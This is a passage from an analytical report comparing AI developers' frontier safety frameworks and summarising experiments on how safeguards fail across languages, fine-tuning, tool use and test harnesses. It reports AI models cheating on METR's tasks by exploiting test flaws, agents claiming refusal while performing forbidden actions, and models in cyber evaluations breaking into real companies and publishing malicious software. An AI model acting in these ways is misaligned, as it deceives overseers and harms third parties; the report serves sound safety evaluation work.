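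The sixfold rule adds little, though. On a test marked out of 100, a model that already scores 20 can't improve sixfold, so Naver would rely on its quarterly schedule. Naver still meets the objective if it also tests every model before release, since it could otherwise train and launch one between two evaluations.

Magic postpones most of the work. It describes four dangers, including cyberattack and help with biological weapons, and promises to develop detailed tests for them, with expert advice, before it deploys a frontier coding model. This is a reasonable adaptation for a start-up, because a firm with a weak model would learn little from an expensive biology trial. It works only if the firm notices in time that its model is no longer weak, since a good test can take months to develop. A promise tied to deployment also gives no protection if someone steals the model before the tests are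 ready.

The companies use similar language for biological thresholds that represent different levels of danger. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. G42's threshold refers to someone with only introductory biology experience, which is about the same as a novice. A model reaches Magic's illustrative level if a non-expert could use it to synthesise a viable pandemic agent. A model that helps a novice with half the steps could reach OpenAI's level but not Magic's, so a firm that replaced OpenAI's level with Magic's would start its safeguards later.

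METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, although Naver has conditions for halting deployment. Whoever decides whether to halt therefore has no stated capability level to compare the test results with. A small company can let its staff choose the test, but if it also leaves the threshold open until the results arrive, the staff will be deciding how much danger is acceptable while a launch is waiting.

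Cohere has made the largest change. Its framework covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. It excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous models because Cohere considers the research on these dangers immature and often unclear about how the harm would happen. However, Cohere has the clearest process of the twelve frameworks for prioritizing risks, which it grades by likelihood and severity.

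On paper, Cohere has replaced the objective of preventing catastrophe with a more ordinary one. Many of its business customers probably do worry more about insecure code than about nuclear weapons, so its list of risks suits its context. But immature research leaves the size of a danger uncertain, so it doesn't justify assuming the danger is small. SaferAI also gave Cohere 0% for evaluating its models' capabilities. A company can leave out catastrophic risks while its models are too weak to cause them, but without capability tests it won't know when that has changed.

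Outside help seems to have made the biggest difference for G42. With SaferAI's advice, G42 scored 90% for stating what its security has to achieve, the highest of any company, while OpenAI scored 10%. G42 aims to make it highly unlikely that even state-backed attackers could steal its most sensitive models. G42 and OpenAI are the only companies that describe having outsiders verify their safeguards against misuse, though both leave this optional. G42 hasn't said in detail which of those safeguards it would use at its highest capability level.

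Magic's framework has conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment, and Naver's has the reverse. Under Naver's conditions, a dangerous model would stay off the market but training could continue, and the framework doesn't specify how the company would protect the weights in the meantime. Magic could stop training a more dangerous model and keep selling its current one. Either company could fix this by adding one sentence that commits it to halting both. Even a small firm could make this commitment, though keeping it may be expensive.

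### A template in the public domain

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the free template based mainly on the EU code, is in the public domain, so a firm can change the text and publish the result under its own name. The August 2025 version includes these tiers:

| Danger | When a model reaches the tier | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | It solves, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours | Protect the weights from most attackers; check users' identities before giving them advanced hacking help; monitor use |
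| Chemical and biological weapons | It does about as well on biology tests as three 2025 models whose developers took precautions against this danger | The same kind of protection, plus thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards; no release of the weights |
| Automated AI research | It completes, half the time, projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | Write a safety case that a board and an outside organisation approve before anyone in the company uses the model |

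The biology tier could save a small firm a great deal of money by letting it compare benchmark scores instead of running its own trial with volunteers. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think added safeguards because their models might have reached a dangerous level. Under the template, a firm presumes that a model with similar scores is dangerous unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise, so missing evidence leads to more caution. The comparison is only fair if the firm tries as hard as those developers did to bring out its model's abilities.

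METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be enough for their tiers, and says developers may choose other tiers. It explains why each kind of ability is dangerous, but not why the threshold should be eight hours instead of four or sixteen. The template also leaves some passages for the developer to write, including the tier for harmful manipulation. A developer that fills these in with vague language would complete the document without setting the measurable tiers that the EU code requires.

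Some of the safeguards suit only certain developers. Identity checks work only when users reach the model through the developer's own service, so a business that downloads the model and runs it offline never goes through them. An open-weight developer could keep the template's thresholds but would have to replace most of the protections that apply after release. Once its model reached the biology tier, the developer couldn't publish the weights.

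### Pausing when competitors carry on

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safety measures were inadequate. A pause now depends partly on whether the company has a significant lead over its rivals. Anthropic cited collective action problems, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). If one developer pauses alone, it falls behind while its competitors continue, and the least careful of them may end up in the lead.

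METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. His comment partly supports Anthropic's argument, since a prepared society wouldn't depend on one company's willingness to fall behind. He also warned that giving up clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single increase seems large enough to justify stopping.

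SaferAI notes that version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already let the company consider lowering its safeguards if another developer created dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model with the same ability gives attackers little new. The EU code exempts models weaker than the best open-weight ones from its security duties for much the same reason. But this only holds if attackers can use the first model. If its developer would identify and report them, an unmonitored alternative is still valuable to them.

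This reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each model is a separate source of danger. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%, and it falls to about 3.9% if one developer stops. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only about one percentage point, but if all five continue for that reason, the public faces nearly five times the risk that any one of them creates.

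A pause by the careful developer could still raise the total risk. This would happen if its absence raised the risk from each of the other four from 1% to more than about 1.25%, perhaps because nobody was left to share safety research. Nobody knows whether the real effect would be that large, or even whether the others' risk would rise or fall. A company that uses competition as a reason to continue should have to publish its evidence each time and let an outsider challenge it before the next stage of training.

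A threshold's wording can also make it depend on competitors' models. In the first version of Meta's framework, which METR quotes, Meta would stop development if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and the company couldn't reduce the risk. If two companies release models with the same ability, neither model uniquely enables the attack. OpenAI instead measures the help its model gives in biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release doesn't change the threshold.

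If a small developer copied Anthropic's condition and promised to pause only when it was well ahead, the promise would almost never apply, because small developers are nearly always behind the leaders. A small developer needs a condition based on its own model and safeguards. Competition is also a weaker argument against pausing for small firms than for large ones, because a pause by a firm that is far behind gives competitors less advantage.

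### Chinese thresholds and Chinese institutions

China's regulator can keep a developer's model off the market. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues describe the national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, which covers 31 risks across a model's whole life. These risks include forbidden content, discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of individual rights and unreliable service.

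These rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophic risks. A model could pass the assessment for all 31 risks and still have a dangerous ability in biology that nobody had tested for. However, a February 2024 draft included an instruction for developers to watch for models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues see this as a precedent for adding such dangers to the required tests.

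China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework goes further on catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 added coverage of the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a scheme for grading risks, while keeping the Communist Party's focus on information content. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to biological risks and loss of control.

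In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that include testing models for safety before release and throughout their life. A new version in July 2025 added a commitment to assess misuse in frontier fields, and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

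The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western company's framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. They published the first version in July 2025 and have since released version 2.0. The framework's "red lines" are outcomes that a developer must not allow, such as a model that makes it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, after which the developer should strengthen safeguards and oversight before continuing.

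This structure keeps the main fixed elements, which are a limit on harm, an earlier warning level and consequences for crossing each one. It also works across borders. When Liu and colleagues first tested recent models against the lines in July 2025, none had crossed a red line. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* summarises updated tests of thirteen American and Chinese models, but in five risk areas instead of the original seven. The updated tests left out biological and chemical risks, so the limits on those risks still applied on paper, but the new results don't show whether any model crossed them.

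A laboratory's framework doesn't bind other companies. Zhang and colleagues would change that by adding two conditions for registration. Each developer of advanced models would have to maintain its own safety framework, with several thresholds above its current model's ability and planned safeguards for each. The developer would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps those from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

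The proposal uses the structure that China already applies to earthquakes and epidemics. The law on emergencies divides the response into four phases, and in September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines that apply them to generative AI. Safety frameworks would mostly serve the first two phases. The proposal works differently for a model whose weights are public:

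| Phase | What a developer would do | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set thresholds and plan safeguards for each | Possible, but only before release |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test the model regularly and watch for suspicious requests | It can still test, but can't see requests to other people's copies |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or withdraw the model and report the incident | It can report, but can't withdraw copies |
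| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate, correct the framework and rehearse | Possible, with fewer records to learn from |

For models that stay on the company's servers, the proposal could give better protection than a voluntary framework, because an official who doesn't profit from the launch could refuse to register the model. But registration wouldn't cover a dangerous model the company used only internally. If regulators always required the same public tests, developers could also train their models to pass them, so part of the test set would have to stay secret and change from year to year.

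It is still undecided who would set the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could let developers choose, as California does, or prescribe safeguards at particular levels of risk. They define an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and consider this consistent with both the most severe level in China's disaster plan and the definition in California's SB 53. A common limit on harm should therefore be possible, since China and California may already roughly agree on how much is too much.

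### A Chinese framework for open weights

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so they need a framework that works after they have given up control. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote one, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), as a companion to version 2.0. It reviews each stage of the original for steps that depend on the developer's control, such as limiting access, monitoring use or withdrawing a model, and proposes replacements for those that wouldn't work for open weights.

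The companion keeps the red and yellow lines but sets more conservative triggers for evaluations before release. How much more conservative depends on how much misuse the missing safeguards would have prevented. Suppose filters and account bans stop 95% of the people who try to misuse a closed model. If the developer published the same model without those safeguards, 20 times as many people would succeed. To keep the risk the same, the developer could publish only a model with which each attempt was 20 times less dangerous.

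Tse and colleagues would judge a model's danger by where people use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how resilient society is. The last factor could be a loophole if a developer considered only its own country. Anyone in the world can download the weights, so the developer would have to plan for the least protected country.

They expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning such models takes expensive hardware and expertise. This is true for now, but they also note that one attacker could remove the safeguards and share the altered model with many others. Those people would still need hardware to run it, which they could probably rent. High costs may slow misuse, but a developer shouldn't treat them as a lasting safeguard.

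The companion says little about how openness affects loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. They plan to cover the topic if such evidence appears. The omission seems too lenient, since the developer can't shut down other people's copies if the model begins to act on its own. But outside researchers can study an open model's internals and may find a problem before it causes harm. Until someone shows which effect is larger, a cautious developer would use the same conservative triggers for this risk.

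Z.ai's involvement matters because the company, which signed as Zhipu, was one of the Seoul signatories that hadn't published the framework they promised. The companion is guidance for open-weight developers in general, so it doesn't fully fulfill that promise. A framework for Z.ai itself would specify who in the company can stop a release and which test results would make them do so.

Most Chinese developers disclose little about their tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen developers published the results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack but hasn't released the results. Government-backed testing provides some of the missing information. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology examined fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and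 judged two of them high risk. In February 2026 the academy added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### What developers report about themselves

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects voluntary reports in which developers answer the same questions about how they manage risk. The shared questions make the reports useful for comparing companies of different sizes and from different countries. But the companies describe their own work, and the OECD found that few systematically checked it against real-world outcomes.

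The OECD simplified reporting for small firms in 2026. A firm with no compliance department is more likely to answer a short form, and a short answer may be more honest than a long one written by a consultant. The OECD should still ask each firm which safeguards it has replaced and how it knows the replacements work. Those answers would be the most useful to other small firms, and regulators can't easily get them elsewhere.

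Reports and frameworks can make a company look better or worse than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests. DeepSeek seems to have tested for dangers without publishing a framework that covers them. SaferAI acknowledges that its ratings may be too high for companies that break detailed promises and too low for those that do careful work without describing it.

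It also graded whether a company had a process, not how good the process was. A company could earn a high mark for its thresholds even if it set them so high that no dangerous model would reach them, or for outside audits even if its auditor knew nothing about biology. To judge quality, someone would have to see the company's internal records and test the safeguards on the model itself.

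## Controlled tests of evaluations and safeguards in new conditions

Researchers can test a safeguard by keeping the model the same and changing one condition, such as the language of the request, the tools the model can use or the software that runs the test. The results show which parts of a protocol stop working when the development context changes. These experiments measure how well safeguards perform, mostly by counting harmful answers or forbidden actions in a laboratory. None of those described here shows that anyone came to harm.

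### The same requests in ten languages

Government AI safety institutes held a first joint test in November 2024, which Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a proof of concept. The institutes' network has since compared safeguards across ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered up to 699 prompts in each language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules).

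People who knew each language judged whether the answers were safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

The gaps were larger in particular categories. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best-scoring language with one model and 14 points below with the other. A developer therefore has to test its own model in the languages its users write in, because it can't estimate those results by subtracting a standard allowance for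 each language from its English score.

Vij and colleagues call their results indicative, partly because they ran most of the tests only once. If a model gives acceptable answers to 80% of the 100 prompts in a category, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

Smaller models can have much wider safety gaps between languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) includes results for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on about 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. An automated grader judged 3% of the English answers unsafe, but 41% of the Swahili ones. It marked another 30% of the Swahili answers as invalid. A developer would report that 59% of the Swahili answers were acceptable if it counted the invalid ones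 as safe, but only 28% if it counted them as failures.

An average across languages is the wrong figure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can write in whichever language has the weakest safeguards. But the answers in those languages may also be less useful to the attacker. Vij and colleagues found more gibberish and invented facts in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Their prompts were mostly about ordinary crimes, not weapons. Their results show that safeguards are somewhat weaker outside English, but not how much more harm this causes.

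### Graders that accept a warning

Most developers can't pay people to read every answer, so they use a second model to grade the first. Vij and colleagues found that such a grader disagreed with their human judges on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the grader often accepted.

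A grader that disagrees with people on 19% of answers can miss a much larger share of the harmful ones. Suppose people judge 250 of 1,000 answers harmful, and the grader disagrees with them on 189 answers. If 126 of those are harmful answers that the grader accepted, it has missed about half of the harmful answers. The 80% detection rate in the earlier example would then be too optimistic.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in 12 South Asian languages, compared its automated grader's judgments with those of bilingual people on 5% of the answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree on 40% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.64 means they agreed on about 78%.

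Graders can also be too strict. People who checked 300 answers from fine-tuned small models judged 136 unsafe, while the automated grader marked 150 unsafe. A developer that doesn't know which way its grader errs can't correct for the error just by adding a safety margin in one direction.

It can correct the result if native speakers check a sample. Let *s* be the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, and *o* the share of all answers that it flags. The true share of harmful answers is then

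p = (o − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader flags 15% of a model's answers in both Japanese and English. In Japanese, the sample shows that the grader catches 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so about 18% of the answers are actually harmful. In English, it catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, so about 14% are actually harmful. A developer that compared only the raw figures would conclude that the model was equally safe in both languages.

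### How translation changes a test

Translated prompts may no longer test what the originals did, and even perfect grading can't fix that. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to test malicious use became invalid. Translators also have to change names, places and literary references, because leaving English names in a translated prompt mixes languages and makes the test less effective. Machine translation confused Cantonese with Mandarin so often that a native speaker had to edit the text heavily.

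Good answers can also be worded differently across languages. Vij and colleagues report that models often avoided direct refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi because a blunt refusal would seem impolite. A grader that looks for a phrase like "I can't help with that" could count an indirect refusal as a failure.

A developer could ask native speakers to write new prompts for each kind of harm. These would test the local safeguards better, but they might be easier or harder than the originals, so the developer could no longer compare scores between languages. It could use a carefully translated set for comparisons and a locally written set to decide whether to release the model. Developers can therefore adjust an evaluation's wording and grader, as long as the evaluation still detects the same harm.

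### Safeguards after someone changes the weights

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures how well safeguards survive fine-tuning and similar changes. The researchers modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways, some hostile and some meant to be harmless, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and modification. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly each answer complied.

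For every model, at least one modification raised its score above 0.74 while reducing its performance on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This was true even of five versions of Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist attacks.

A score of 0.74 isn't a probability of harm. The 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, so even a fully compliant one might be little help with a catastrophic attack. Hossain and colleagues also found that some modifications produced models that looked harmful but had lost much of their ability, so they limited how much loss they would accept. The results show that refusals are easy to remove, but they don't show what people could do with the modified models.

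Designers of tamper-resistant safeguards tend to overestimate how much hostile fine-tuning the safeguards can withstand. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best safeguards lasted several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes earlier research in which small changes to the test, such as a new random seed, overturned favourable conclusions about two safeguards. The paper also notes that once a model is released, attackers choose how long to train it. A safeguard that survives a 1,000-step test may therefore still fail against an attacker who runs 5,000.

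Few developers seem to run such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning done before release.

### Whether filtering the training data lasts better

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model has less hidden knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute, and the models trained on filtered data did no worse on unrelated subjects.

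The filtered models were still poor at answering questions about such biology after 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopaedia text, as a business might do with its own documents. This quickly undid the best-known added safeguard but did not make the filtered models any better at answering the biology questions.

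Other experiments point the same way. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with the size of the model. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that actively suppressed medical knowledge, which made the knowledge harder to restore, with less loss of general ability. *DETER* cautions that tests of medical knowledge in models of about a billion parameters can't establish what would happen with dangerous abilities in larger models.

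The same caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*. Its models are small by current standards, and it tested them with multiple-choice and similar questions, which measure what a model knows, not whether it could guide someone through an attack. The longest hostile fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two processors, whereas a well-funded group could continue for months.

Filtered models can also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, added after training, reduced this problem, but no combination they tested withstood every attack. They argue that a model adds little when a person could find the same information with a search engine. This seems too optimistic for long technical documents, which a novice may need the model to explain. A firm that connects a filtered model to a search tool should therefore test it again.

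Small firms rarely train models from scratch, so most can't filter the training data themselves. They can choose a base model whose developer did, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading developers that mentioned filtering hadn't said precisely what they removed or how they checked the results. A firm that further trains such a model on a pharmaceutical client's biology papers could also restore some of what the filter removed.

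The refusal safeguard is the most sensitive element in an open-weight release. A developer that plans to release a model's weights should base its decision on how the model behaves after serious attempts to modify it.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by searching a database or sending a payment. Developers usually test refusals in chat, where the model can only write. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools and asked them to do forbidden things, such as export patients' records. They repeated the requests under three sets of standing instructions: one that was neutral, one that reminded the model to check that each action was authorised, and one that encouraged it to use its tools. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model attempted no forbidden action. Each figure comes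 from about 750 runs and has a margin of error of at most about 4 percentage points.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Models also sometimes refused in words but carried out the request anyway. Even with the safety reminder, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs. Anyone who read only the text would have counted these cases as successful refusals.

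Claude's lead overstates its safety, because under neutral instructions it used no tools in 74% of runs and so could not take a forbidden action in them. In runs where a model used at least one tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek improved when encouraged to use tools because, for unclear reasons, it then used them less. A firm that adapts a cautious model to do more work for its customers could lose most of this apparent safety.

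A small firm rewrites standing instructions like these for every customer. In this experiment they changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 points, so a developer should treat them as part of the safeguard and repeat its tests after changing them. The tests need not cost much, since Cartagena and Teixeira ran about 17,500 for roughly $120.

They also tried software that blocks forbidden actions from outside the model. It didn't noticeably reduce the number of times the models attempted those actions, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. It did reduce how often private data appeared in the models' answers, by 6 points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7. For a small firm, strict limits on what a tool can do are probably a better use of resources than further refusal training.

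*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five open-weight models. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. The wording changed along with the setting, because the versions with tools also named the tools. But Cartagena and Teixeira compared requests that named the tools with requests that didn't, and found a significant difference for only one of their six models, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Another limitation is that some models may refuse a request once and accept it the next time, even in chat.

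The harness around a model, which is the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory, can weaken its refusals even when the request stays the same. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four GPT models into five scientific harnesses and sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each. GPT-5.2 by itself gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests. This rate rose to 20%, 24% and 72% in three of the harnesses and hardly changed in the other two.

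With 50 requests, a rise from 2% to 20% is a rise from one harmful answer to ten, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 10% to 34%.

The newest model in the study, GPT-6-Luna, gave harmful answers to plain requests no more often inside the harnesses than outside them. But a more persistent automated attack succeeded on 8% to 30% of requests inside the harnesses, compared with 2% outside. A firm that tested only plain requests would have missed this increase.

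The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that tools raised the rate of failed refusals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with rule violations rising from zero in chat to as high as 85% with tools. These figures depend on the tools, the requests and the definition of a violation, so a developer can't use them to adjust its own test results.

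None of these experiments demonstrated real harm. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned invented records. Lee and colleagues had another model judge the chemistry and did not ask experts whether the answers would work, so an answer judged harmful may contain a useless recipe. The privacy tests come closer to showing real harm, because an agent that exported real records would cause harm by doing so.

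The evaluation fails here because refusals in chat are poor evidence of how an agent will behave. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the complete agent again whenever its model, instructions, tools or control software change. A small firm that changes its instructions every week could run a short automated test each time and run the full set only for new models or tools. It should also keep results for the model alone, to tell whether its own software caused a problem.

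### Scores that depend on the test software

The harness can change what a model seems able to do as well as what it refuses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. On its non-public version, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model has to write down whatever it needs to remember. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

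| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a laboratory required stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on this test. Astra would score below that threshold at every level of effort with the Standard harness and above it at every level with the other harness. The same would happen with any threshold between 63% and 96%, so the choice of harness alone would determine whether the model needed stronger safeguards. Developers use the same kind of software to test for dangerous abilities, though these games don't measure them.

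An older model showed the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company changed how the harness handled the model's memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

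Results from different harnesses are easy to compare by mistake. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. In an equivalence check, the dangerous mistake would be the reverse, in which a firm tests its old model with a good harness and its new one with a poor harness. The new model could then appear no more capable than the old one when it is far more capable.

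A small developer that adopts another laboratory's threshold therefore has to adopt its test conditions too, including the harness, reasoning effort, time allowed and scoring rules. The developer can check its set-up by running a public model whose score the original laboratory has published. If the laboratory got 55% and the developer gets 40%, the developer should find out what its set-up lacks. Adding 15 points to every result wouldn't work, because the loss varies. Astra lost about 36 points at maximum effort with the Standard harness and about 80 at low effort.

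The right harness also depends on what the firm wants to know. A common harness is useful for comparing models, though it may suit some of them better than others. To test whether a model crosses a danger threshold, the firm should use the best harness that a user or thief could obtain. The firm can change the harness as long as it keeps to the same standard of elicitation.

### When the model cheats on the test

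Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test to reveal hidden information about how its work would be checked. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

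| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of competing models. A small firm may not have such evidence.

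The tiers for cyberattack and automated AI research in METR's free template both start at eight hours. All three estimates are above that, but a weaker model could land above or below the threshold depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a small firm gives its model 100 eight-hour tasks. The model solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. If cheating counts as failure, the model scores 40% and stays below the threshold. If cheating counts as success, it scores 60% and crosses it. If the firm discards the 20 tasks the model cheated on, it scores 40 out of 80, or exactly half.

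Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the firm wants to know whether the model does useful work. It is risky for a safety threshold, because a model that finds a flaw in the test has shown some of the skill a hacker needs. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, since the shortcut may exist only in that badly built test. The firm should fix the flaws and rerun the 20 tasks. Until then, it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and it should apply the stronger safeguards.

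METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. A firm that rewrites or translates the instructions may therefore change its result even if it keeps the same tasks, harness and scoring rule. It would need to read a sample of the runs from each version, not just the final scores, to find out whether the amount of cheating had changed.

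## Incidents in which a test protocol failed in a new setting

In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Testers usually switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests, since they learn little from a model that refuses to attack anything. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. In most of these incidents, a developer supplied the model, a contractor supplied the test environment, and nobody confirmed that the environment was closed off from the internet.

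### One contractor and four developers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes incidents in the test environment of its contractor Irregular, a security company that tests new models for leading laboratories. Claude models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

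Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which occurred in January in another evaluation built by the same contractor.

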